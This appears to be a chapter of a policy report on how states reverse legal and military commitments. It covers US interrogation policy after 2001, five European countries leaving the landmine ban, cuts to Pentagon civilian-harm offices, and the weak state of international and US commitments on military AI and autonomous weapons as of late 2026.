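Soldiers were assigned to the story by lottery, so the two groups should have been alike in everything else, and the difference between them is very probably due to the story. This is the experiment's advantage over the comparison of West Point with ROTC. It does not extend to Joyce's most striking finding, that the drop was concentrated among soldiers the Americans had trained, because American training was not assigned by lottery. It went to the earliest recruits, who had also served longest and joined closest to the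 war. Only 49 soldiers in the sample had no American training, and 22 of them heard the story, so the result for them is very uncertain.

Among soldiers who heard no story, those with more American training supported human rights and democracy more strongly. A survey only about principles would have made them look like the army's most reliable members. Joyce asked two Liberian officers what they would do if human rights and civilian control came into conflict, and they answered "Egypt". They meant the Egyptian army's decision not to fire on protesters in 2011, two years before it overthrew the elected president.

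### From answers to conduct

The soldiers in these surveys did not have to act on the dilemmas they were given. To get closer to combat, Bell asked US Army veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan about the officers who had led them. Veterans reported that leaders trained at West Point enforced the law of war more than other leaders did. These leaders also seemed to put more emphasis on ethics and on protecting civilians, but those two differences were not statistically significant. West Point graduates were no stricter than others about rules in general, so general strictness is a less likely explanation for their greater enforcement of the law of war.

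Veterans whose leaders had told them that protecting civilians was part of being an American soldier were much more likely to say their unit had made this a priority. The link held after Bell controlled for discipline, morale, enemy threat, time under fire and other conditions. But each veteran supplied both answers, and his pride in his old unit, or bitterness toward it, will tend to push both in the same direction. Independent reports of civilian casualties would be a better test.

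Anonymous wartime surveys get less flattering answers. When an Army mental health team surveyed troops in Iraq in 2006, only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Only 55 percent of soldiers and 40 percent of Marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. Their forces had been running a law-of-war programme for more than thirty years.

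Soldiers who break the laws of war often know what those laws require. In 2020 an Australian inquiry led by the judge Paul Brereton reported credible information that special forces soldiers had unlawfully killed prisoners and civilians in Afghanistan in 23 incidents. Some soldiers had carried spare weapons and radios to place beside the dead for photographs. Planting this evidence shows that they knew the rule, and the inquiry found no suggestion that anyone had thought the killings lawful. The soldiers' immediate group had developed its own idea of what was acceptable, even though the army had official doctrine, courses and lawyers in place.

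Other breaches have little to do with attitudes. In October 2015 an American gunship destroyed a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew were looking for a different building, which Taliban fighters had taken over. Military investigators blamed equipment failures, human error and a failure to follow procedures. A working system for checking the target against the list of protected sites would probably have helped much more than better values.

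One wartime study suggests that training can improve conduct, at least for a while. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Christopher Warner and colleagues, 2011) assessed a programme in which leaders in a US Army brigade in Iraq discussed film clips with their own soldiers. Soldiers surveyed after the training reported less misconduct and more willingness to report it than those surveyed before. There was no untrained comparison group, so a quieter period in the war could account for some of the change. Soldiers may also have learned which answers their commanders wanted.

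There is little direct evidence on how long the effects last. Bell's surveys did not follow the same trainees into their careers, although his veterans' reports hint that West Point's influence survived into combat. The best sign of a longer-lasting effect comes from Joyce's unprompted soldiers, who still supported the norms more strongly about ten years after the Americans had trained them. But because they joined so soon after a civil war, they might have felt the same without the training.

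Armies also lose the people they have trained. If a random 15 percent of a force left every year, 44 percent of those who had taken a course would still be serving five years after the course ended, and 20 percent after ten. Senior officers stay longer than privates, so the old lessons would last longest among them. A government could therefore weaken a rule over time by no longer teaching it, without changing the manual.

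Liberia's army lost its training in the laws of war, human rights and relations with civilian leaders, though no one set out to end it. The first recruits had three weeks of classes on these subjects, which the State Department cut after the first group to save money. When the Liberians took over training, they lacked the instructors and funds to continue it properly. Joyce reports that when an American team came in 2017 to help design new courses, it found one working computer on the training base and none of the earlier teaching material.

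## Case histories of reversal

Neglect led Liberia's army to stop teaching the laws of war. In other cases, governments set out to change rules already built into their law or armed forces. The best documented of these are American interrogation policy after 2001, five European countries' withdrawal from the landmine ban, and the Pentagon's cuts since early 2025 to its work on civilian casualties.

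### Interrogation after 2001

In September 2001, the American ban on torture rested on a treaty, two criminal statutes and an Army manual. The United States had ratified the UN convention against torture in 1994, and Congress had made torture committed abroad in an official capacity a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, or by death if the victim died. A 1996 law also made serious breaches of the Geneva Conventions a federal crime. The Army's manual prohibited the use of force in interrogations, but it did not cover the CIA, which had few trained interrogators.

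In March 2002 the CIA took custody of Abu Zubaydah, a Palestinian whom it wrongly believed to be one of al Qaeda's leaders. In July its contractors proposed to waterboard him, that is, to tie him down and pour water over a cloth on his face so that he would feel he was drowning. Agency lawyers feared that the interrogators could be prosecuted, and the head of the Justice Department's criminal division refused to promise in advance not to prosecute them.

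On 1 August, the Office of Legal Counsel, a Justice Department unit whose opinions other agencies treat as binding, gave the CIA the legal approval it needed. Two of the office's lawyers, John Yoo and Jay Bybee, concluded that physical pain was torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death, and that Congress could not limit interrogations the president ordered in wartime. A second memorandum approved ten techniques for use on Abu Zubaydah, and the CIA began waterboarding him three days later.

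The statute still constrained the CIA somewhat, because its officers wanted written legal cover and stopped when they lost it. In June 2004, soon after photographs of abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq appeared, newspapers published the first memorandum. Jack Goldsmith, co-author of *The Limits of International Law* and by then head of the Office of Legal Counsel, withdrew it, and the CIA's director suspended the techniques. The replacement opinion that December called torture abhorrent, but a footnote preserved the earlier approvals, and secret opinions in May 2005 approved the techniques again.

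Objections came sooner inside the armed forces. In December 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved harsher methods for Guantánamo Bay, including stress positions and the use of dogs. Alberto Mora, the Navy's civilian general counsel, warned that he would put his objections in a signed memorandum, and Rumsfeld withdrew the approval six weeks after giving it. The Pentagon's working group then rejected the uniformed lawyers' objections, but the list of methods Rumsfeld approved in April 2003 was shorter than the one it had recommended.

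Congress passed the Detainee Treatment Act in December 2005, after the Senate had backed Senator John McCain's amendment by 90 votes to 9. The act limited interrogations in military custody to the methods in the Army manual and banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in American custody anywhere. The CIA paused again. But the manual still did not bind the agency, which could return to other methods if government lawyers found that they complied with the ban.

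Six months later the Supreme Court decided *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*. Salim Hamdan, a Yemeni who had been Osama bin Laden's driver, had challenged the military commission due to try him. Five of the eight justices who took part ruled that the commission was unlawful and that the Geneva Conventions' minimum standard of treatment applied. They applied the conventions through an act of Congress, the 1950 code of military justice, which tied such commissions to the laws of war. José Ernesto Medellín lost his case two years later partly because no comparable statute covered the consular treaty.

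Hamdan's case concerned trials, but the War Crimes Act of 1996 then punished any breach of the Geneva Conventions' minimum standard of treatment, so the ruling exposed CIA interrogators to prosecution. In September 2006 President Bush announced that the CIA had moved the last 14 prisoners in its secret prisons to Guantánamo, and he asked Congress to reduce the interrogators' legal risk. In October Congress narrowed the act, retroactive to 1997, so that treatment that was only degrading was no longer a crime under it. An executive order of July 2007 let the CIA resume interrogations with fewer methods and without waterboarding. In March 2008 Bush vetoed a bill that would have limited the agency to the methods in the Army's interrogation manual.

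Barack Obama issued an executive order two days after taking office that limited the interrogation of detainees in armed conflict to techniques in the Army's field manual, and Congress wrote that limit into law in November 2015. The law also bars the manual from allowing force or threats of force. It requires the Pentagon to publish any change 30 days before it takes effect, so a defence secretary can no longer rewrite the manual quietly, as was possible in 2006.

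In January 2017 newspapers obtained a draft order on reopening the CIA's prisons. President Trump said he thought torture worked but would defer to his defence secretary, James Mattis, who opposed it. Trump never issued the order. Mattis's opposition and the statute both weighed against it, so we can't separate their effects in this case.

Some of the damage remains. Congress has not put degrading treatment back into the war-crimes statute, and the Justice Department closed its last inquiry in 2012 without charging anyone. Senate investigators later counted at least 119 CIA prisoners and found that interrogators had used the special methods on at least 39.

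### Which agencies had absorbed the law

Jimenez Bacardi (2015), in *Speaking Law to War*, asks why the Bush administration backed away from interrogation methods that it believed were saving lives. He assesses how far the law on prisoners had become part of the approval procedures, training, legal advice and professional culture of six bodies: the White House counsel's office, the National Security Council, the Office of Legal Counsel, the State Department, the Defense Department and the CIA. He then follows the policy dispute through four stages: argument within each agency, argument between agencies, the operations themselves, and later review.

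He finds that during the Vietnam War the law's hold on these bodies was too weak to end torture by Americans at any point. He rates its hold after 2001 as medium, too weak to prevent the programme but strong enough to reverse it.

The unevenness between agencies helps explain how the programme started. The State Department's legal adviser, William Taft, objected in early 2002 to setting the Geneva Conventions aside, and the FBI pulled its agents out of Abu Zubaydah's interrogation. The White House bypassed the State Department, whose lawyers did not see the August memoranda beforehand. So the officials most likely to object never had the argument between agencies that Jimenez Bacardi describes as the second stage. They were able to make their case at the review stage, after the CIA's inspector general had criticized the programme and reporters had obtained the memoranda.

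Jimenez Bacardi's comparison covers only two wars, fought more than thirty years apart, and a rating of "medium" comes close to restating what happened. Changes in fear may also explain part of the outcome. He notes that states torture most when they feel threatened, and by 2006 five years had passed without a second attack on the scale of September 2001. He also counts as a violation any method outside the 2006 Army manual, which is a slightly lenient standard because human rights groups object to an appendix that lets interrogators limit some prisoners to four hours of sleep a day.

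### Five departures from the landmine ban

Members of the 1997 Ottawa Treaty promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make or keep anti-personnel mines, and the treaty allows no reservations (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). A government that wants even a few mines for its border therefore has to leave the treaty. Withdrawal takes effect six months after the United Nations receives notice. If the state is at war when the six months end, it must wait until the war is over.

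In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and Finland's government followed two weeks later. All five countries border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has mined Ukraine heavily. Latvia's parliament was the first to vote on leaving, in mid-April, according to Counter-IED Report's *Campaigners sound alarm as European nations move to exit landmine ban*. The notice dates below come from Human Rights Watch (2025).

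| Country | Joined | Parliament's vote, 2025 | Notice, 2025 | Exit in effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 2005 | 16 April, 66 to 14 | 27 June | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 8 May, 107 to 0 | 27 June | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 4 June, 81 to 1 | 27 June | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 19 June, 157 to 18 | 10 July | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 25 June, 413 to 15 | 20 August | 20 February 2026 |

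These governments needed far more consent than an American president does to leave a treaty, and they got it easily. Tsebelis's theory allows for this, since veto players protect a rule only while they disagree about it. All five countries had stayed in the treaty through many changes of governing party, but they left once nearly every party had come to the same view of Russia. Protests from at least 22 other members, the UN secretary-general and more than 100 Nobel laureates had no visible effect.

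All five countries that decided to leave the Mine Ban Treaty had joined after it entered into force in 1999, and Finland and Poland joined last. Finnemore and Sikkink's norm life cycle explains why states adopt a norm and doesn't predict which of them will drop it, but late adopters may have fewer defenders of the norm at home. Norway, which hosted the negotiations in 1997, also borders Russia and has stayed. But its border is short and in the far north, so its soldiers may need mines less.

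Most of the five did not keep the rule once the treaty stopped binding them. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) lists Poland among the countries that appear to be producing or developing antipersonnel mines, and reports that Finland, Latvia and Lithuania intend to develop or acquire them. Estonia is on neither list. Poland wants almost 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers, and Finland plans to start making one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). By 2016, each of these two countries had destroyed a stock of about a million mines, which it now has to replace. UNN's *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention on the Prohibition of Anti-Personnel Mines* (2026) reports that Lithuania will spend hundreds of millions of euros on mines.

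Ukraine could not leave in the same way because it was at war. In July 2025 it announced that it would "suspend" the treaty until the fighting ended. Human Rights Watch considers the suspension unlawful and reports that Ukraine has since made and used mines, some of them dropped by drones. The wartime clause is meant to keep a country bound by the ban when it is most tempted to break it, but the other members have found no way to enforce the clause against a country under invasion.

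The Mine Ban Treaty had 166 members before five left. Lebanon has since joined, and the treaty had 162 members in November 2026. The five departures are the first in its history and, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

### American landmine policy

The United States never joined the Ottawa Treaty, and its own limits on anti-personnel mines rest mostly on presidential policy. George W. Bush dropped Bill Clinton's pledge to join. Barack Obama then banned production of the mines in 2014, and later their use outside Korea. The production ban changed little in practice, because the country had made no such mines since 1997 and still had a little over three million, according to the law website Just Security.

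Trump cancelled the Obama policy in January 2020. The Pentagon announced, in the name of acting assistant secretary Mercado, that mines, like other conventional weapons, were a matter for the defence secretary and not the president. Pentagon officials were still applying Trump's policy in April 2021 (Roque 2021), and Joe Biden restored the Korea limit in June 2022. In late 2024 the United States announced two transfers of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, a party to the ban, according to Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty Intersessional Meeting* (2026).

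In Trump's second term, the Department of War (2025) replaced Biden's policy on mines with interim rules, in a memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 2 December 2025. The rules set no geographic limits and let the heads of the military's combatant commands approve the use of mines and tell the secretary afterwards. Hegseth asked for a permanent policy within 90 days and kept the interim rules in force until he signs one. According to Amnesty International USA, the memorandum became public only on 19 December.

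Each of the last three reversals came sooner after a change of president than the one before it. Trump took three years in his first term, Biden took 17 months, and Trump took less than 11 months in his second term. With only three cases this may be chance, but each new administration can also start from its own party's old policy, so it has less to write.

Some limits have outlasted all these changes. American forces still may not use "persistent" mines, which stay live indefinitely. Every mine must destroy itself within 30 days and have a back-up that disables it if that fails. The interim rules also follow a 1996 protocol on mines that the Senate approved in 1999. The protocol does not require all of these limits, so habit or law alone doesn't explain them. A simpler reason is that the mines in the American arsenal already have these features, so the forces give up almost nothing by keeping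 the limits.

The looser policy may already have had effects. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) quotes the campaigners' annual survey, which found visual evidence that American aircraft may have scattered anti-vehicle mines in or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026. The Ottawa Treaty does not ban these mines.

### Civilian-harm offices since 2025

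The laws of war require armed forces to take precautions to spare civilians, and since 2018 Congress has added further duties. One statute requires the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties and a senior official who oversees compliance with it. Another, from December 2022, requires the defence secretary to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which collects lessons from past strikes and helps commands apply them.

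Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had ordered a wider plan after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. It contained 133 actions for the department to finish by September 2025. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that work was well under way by February 2025, but that the department had been slow to hire and had named the offices responsible for each action only two months earlier.

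That month the acting head of policy and the Army secretary separately proposed abolishing the centre or cutting it sharply. The Army also wanted to drop the plan and the department's written policy on civilian harm. On 29 May the department asked Congress to repeal the statute that requires the centre. A year later Congress had not repealed it, and as of April 2026 Hegseth had announced no decision on the proposals.

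Officials did not wait for one. The steering committee did not meet after December 2024, and by March 2025 one command had lost most of its civilian-harm staff. The Army stopped funding a database of civilian-harm reports that was due to open in October 2025. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) says the centre went from about 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of September. It describes this as a cut of about two thirds, but a fall from 40 to nine is more than three quarters.

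The law required the department to publish those numbers in a yearly report on the centre. The remaining staff still ran a week-long course in June 2025 for people who assess civilian harm, and wrote a classified study of the American air campaign in Yemen earlier that year.

The department says it is obeying both statutes because it has named the senior official and the centre still has full-time staff. The inspector general replied that the law also requires the official to oversee a working policy and the centre to perform listed tasks. He asked for a plan to comply, but the under secretary for policy declined to write one, and the recommendation remained open. The department had also refused to let the inspectors watch a steering committee meeting.

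The response in Congress has mostly been verbal. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) quotes one accusation: "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm." Neither statute gives outsiders a right to sue, so no judge has had to decide whether the accusation is correct.

Just Security points out that the statutes formally kept the centre and the written policy from disappearing without a vote in Congress. The loss of staff and tools has still had practical effects. The Intercept (2026) reports that, on the day the inspector general's findings came out, the commander in charge of the war in Iran said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The cancelled database could have helped to corroborate them. A former head of harm assessments at the centre told The Intercept that even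 the inspector general's report was a "whitewash" that understated the damage.

### Military lawyers

On 21 February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. The Navy's post was already vacant. He said he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks to a president's orders. The top lawyers' offices, the 2004 law on their independent advice and the Pentagon's law-of-war programme stayed in place.

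Rank-and-file military lawyers also had less time for their usual work. In September 2025 the Pentagon agreed to lend up to 600 of them to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges.

The dispute over killing at sea resembled the one over interrogation. In September 2025 American forces began destroying boats that the government said were carrying drugs. According to press reports that November, the senior lawyer at the command responsible had doubted that the strikes were legal, but his superiors had gone ahead, relying on an Office of Legal Counsel opinion. The Pentagon denied that any of its lawyers had objected. If the reports are right, a military lawyer raised legal concerns before the operation, as Mora and the service lawyers had over interrogation, and the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion again prevailed.

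### Early signs and time gained

Formal change came late in the American cases, if it came at all. In 2025, staff were leaving by March, but the request for repeal did not go to Congress until the end of May. The steering committee on civilian harm had met about every four months, so an attentive outsider could have noticed by that spring that the meetings had stopped. In 2002, the first sign was that lawyers who normally saw such legal opinions did not receive them, which nobody outside the government could have observed.

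Public signs preceded the landmine withdrawals. Lithuania gave notice in September 2024 that it was leaving the separate treaty on cluster munitions, for much the same reasons as the later landmine withdrawals. Ukraine promised in 2023 to investigate claims that its forces had used banned mines, but Human Rights Watch was still waiting for results in June 2026.

| Anchor | Pressure begins | What gives way | Time gained |
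|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal ban on torture | July 2002, proposal to waterboard | August 2002, legal approval | About a month |
| Ottawa Treaty and parliamentary votes | March 2025, ministers recommend leaving | December 2025 to February 2026, exits | 9 to 11 months |
| Finland's destroyed mines | January 2026, exit | 2028, planned production | Two years or more |
| US presidential landmine policy | January 2025, new president | December 2025, new rules | Over 10 months |
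| Civilian protection centre's statute | February 2025, proposals to abolish it | September 2025, nine staff left | Under 8 months; the legal duty remains |
| Law on military lawyers' independence | January 2025, new defence secretary | February 2025, dismissals | About a month |

The times are not strictly comparable. Trump's officials probably took ten months to reverse the landmine policy because they had more pressing business, since nothing prevented them from acting sooner. The Ottawa Treaty delayed reversal by about as long, but it also gave the other members six months' public notice, while the American memorandum was not made public for 17 days. Destroying the weapons delayed reversal the longest, and the delay did not depend on any official defending it.

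Statutes did more to help restore commitments than to delay their reversal. The torture laws held the CIA up for only a few weeks in 2002, but fear of them led it to pause in 2004 and 2005, and they gave the *Hamdan* ruling its force. Any recovery of the civilian protection centre would start from the law that still requires the centre and from an archive. In 2025 its remaining staff gathered the guidance and training material that they and the commands had produced and put it on a classified network open to the rest of the department. This left more material than the American team found on the Liberian training base.

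## The record on AI commitments

By December 2026 governments had made many commitments to one another about AI, but almost none limited what a state may develop. Most were about keeping a person involved in the use of force, or about whom to contact when something goes wrong. The strictest rules on AI were national laws that no treaty required, so a government could repeal most of them without breaking a commitment to another state.

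### Washington and Beijing

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Each government reported this in its own account of the meeting, and they signed no joint text.

In the United States, the promise had some written backing. Three weeks before Lima, the White House had issued a framework on AI in military and intelligence work, alongside National Security Memorandum-25. The framework required agencies to keep a human in the loop in actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That December, Congress added a statement of policy to the yearly defence act. It says that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out such a decision, but it carries no penalty.

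The framework lasted about nineteen months. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds Memorandum-25 "and associated guidance". Its public text does not mention nuclear weapons. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may have restored the prohibition, but foreign governments can't rely on it if they can't read it. Neither country has renounced the Lima promise. In the United States, the main public support for that promise is now the policy statement, which only Congress can remove and which no court is likely to enforce.

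China has published no comparable order. The Central Military Commission, the party body through which Xi commands the armed forces, may have issued one internally. Beijing once ran its export controls this way, through orders that foreigners could not see.

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) classes these steps as confidence-building measures, voluntary arrangements that help rivals communicate, because they include no enforcement or verification. According to the commentary, a false AI-generated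 intelligence report nearly started a war between the two countries that spring, during the American campaign against Iran. Neither government has confirmed that the new channel would cover such a case.

The dialogue was due to meet by November. *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, links to an 11 November item in which the US treasury secretary announced the dialogue's launch.

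Channels of this kind can later gain a permanent office within each government. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 was only a communications link. In 1987 they agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry. Once these offices existed, they could take on new problems, and in 2013 the two governments had them handle cyber incidents as well, which nobody had foreseen in 1963. According to War on the Rocks, Barack Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about election interference.

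Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that both sides agreed that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

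These statements describe different promises. The first would cover every drone strike. A commander could satisfy the last by approving an air campaign and then letting a machine pick the targets. The Czech news site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* also raises the question of whether a person would have to approve the whole operation or each attack.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains the understanding. The Chinese account is much more general. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should prevent AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. That is close to what Beijing had already said in September. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in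 charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

Koh's account of internalization depends on lawyers and officials who can point to a rule, but the understanding has no rule of its own, only a television interview with a finance minister, who runs neither the armed forces nor their doctrine. Downs and colleagues would also ask how much the understanding requires. It probably requires little at present, since the Pentagon says that a person is always in the loop for critical decisions. It could require a good deal more in a few years if autonomous weapons came to matter in battle, just as the ABM treaty came to require more over time.

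### Why both governments resist limits on development

The American government mainly argues that it is in a race. Trump has repeatedly said that whoever wins on AI wins. Bessent claims that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. The June memorandum on national security AI blames the "undue bureaucracy" of earlier administrations for slowing adoption while competitors deployed AI with little regard for human oversight.

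The other American argument is about money and sovereignty. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reports. But Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, quotes him as open to "reasonable" regulation, though "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". He also said that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules.

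China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and it opposes using technological monopolies and coercive measures to hold others back. Chinese officials can point to American chip controls as an example. China's latest five-year plan, as quoted by War on the Rocks, calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. But a 2021 Chinese position paper warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts, and Beijing has proposed to address this danger through rules on use.

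Each government's argument gives the other a reason to reject limits. If American laboratories must stay ahead because Chinese models are dangerous, Chinese planners can make the same argument about American models. The argument about sovereignty is different because it would still apply if the race ended, and a verified agreement would not answer it. According to War on the Rocks, states are also reluctant to give up any military advantage from AI because nobody knows how large it will be.

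### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

The longest-running talks on military AI take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. For more than ten years, its members have discussed lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. In 2019 they endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use such weapons.

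Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be binding (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding text. About 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters). The convention decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties could have blocked it.

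The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The experts have two years to develop an instrument and will recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a negotiating mandate (News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). The Red Cross cited a resolution that a General Assembly committee had approved the month before, in which 163 states called for negotiations. Such resolutions aren't binding, and the large vote did not persuade the governments whose consent mattered.

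Existing law applies to autonomous weapons, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take precautions in attack. A new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons would add a text that parliaments could write into statutes and officers could put into manuals. American forces still follow the convention's 1996 protocol on mines. Until a protocol on autonomous weapons exists, governments have no agreed rule specific to these weapons to implement.

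### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organization separate from the European Union, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, in May 2024. The convention covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each party can either apply the convention or address the risks by other means. The convention exempts activities that protect national security and doesn't cover national defence, so it would not restrain a military laboratory.

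The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, at least three of them Council of Europe members, have ratified it. There is no clear confirmation that enough have done so. The European Parliament voted by 455 to 101 for the EU to join, but the EU's governments still had to give final approval, the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua reported. North Macedonia has signed, and its justice minister praised states' freedom to fit the convention to their own legal systems, according to the news site Meta.mk. The country's next steps are to study its laws and then change them. The United States signed in September 2024, under Biden, and has shown no sign of ratifying.

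The EU's AI Act was already law when the convention opened for signature, and it covers much of the same ground in far more detail. The domestic commitment also came first in the American weapons bans. If the EU joins the convention, the main effect in Europe would be that weakening the AI Act below the convention's standards would breach a treaty.

### The Pentagon's directive

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, an internal document, is the nearest thing to an anchor for promises about autonomous weapons. Deputy Defense Secretary Ash Carter signed it in November 2012, and the department revised it in January 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and senior officials must review some designs before development and again before use. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the revision,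 said the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

Three weeks after the revision, the State Department published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which offered other governments similar principles. The first version asked states to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons, but the version that opened for endorsement that November left this out. More than fifty states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. It is not binding, and the directive gives it practical effect in the United States.

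The directive is now under revision. The June 2026 memorandum gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required yearly reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before. It is not publicly clear whether the department met the deadline. Regular review lets officials keep a rule current as the technology changes, but it also gives each administration a yearly opportunity to loosen the rule without having to explain why it reopened the question.

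Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told senators in May that the directive "absolutely needs updating" and that policy in this field would change more often than before. He was answering Joni Ernst, the subcommittee's chair, who had asked whether the rules were keeping pace with a group that develops unmanned systems. The Pentagon wanted to raise that group's budget from $225 million to $55 billion in one year (The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*).

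So far Congress has mostly required the department to keep it informed. One defence act requires the department to notify the armed services committees when it changes the directive, and another requires regular reports on autonomous weapons that it approves or fields. A third, for fiscal 2026, adds a provision on waivers of the directive. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists this provision as enacted in its entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. These provisions leave the secretary free to change the directive but make it harder to do so without at least the committees noticing.

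In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act that would go much further. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), it would put the review process into statute and spell out what human judgment requires, including a way for operators to stop the system and a record of how it chose its targets. It would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee's Republican majority accepted this language, most of which came from a Democratic bill. The same draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

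The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. Congress had still not settled the matter on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged it to include strong protections. If it became law, the Senate text would rely on the Pentagon's testing office to check that autonomous weapons work as expected, and the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. A duty that Congress assigns to an office without staff can go unmet, as happened with the civilian-harm offices.

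Meanwhile, the doctrine around the directive has been changing. In April 2026 the Joint Staff approved new principles for choosing targets without announcing them, and the latest version of the doctrine available to the public dates from 2018. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes passages from the new document that anticipate "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and say future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". The document acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

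The administration has also removed a limit that companies had imposed. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. In February and March the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The June memorandum makes this general policy and tells agencies to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against it. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, observe that the memorandum leaves accountability for AI with the military chain of command and gives outside regulators no role. It also creates no rights enforceable in court.

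Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth proposed the command in September and that the Pentagon set near-term deadlines for establishing it two months later. If Legro is right about organizational culture, creating the command may matter more than the wording of the directive, and the chance to agree on a limit before the command exists is passing.

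### Laws on AI companies

The EU's AI Act is the most developed law governing AI companies. As an EU regulation, it applies directly in every member state. It bans some uses, such as scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, and imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes.

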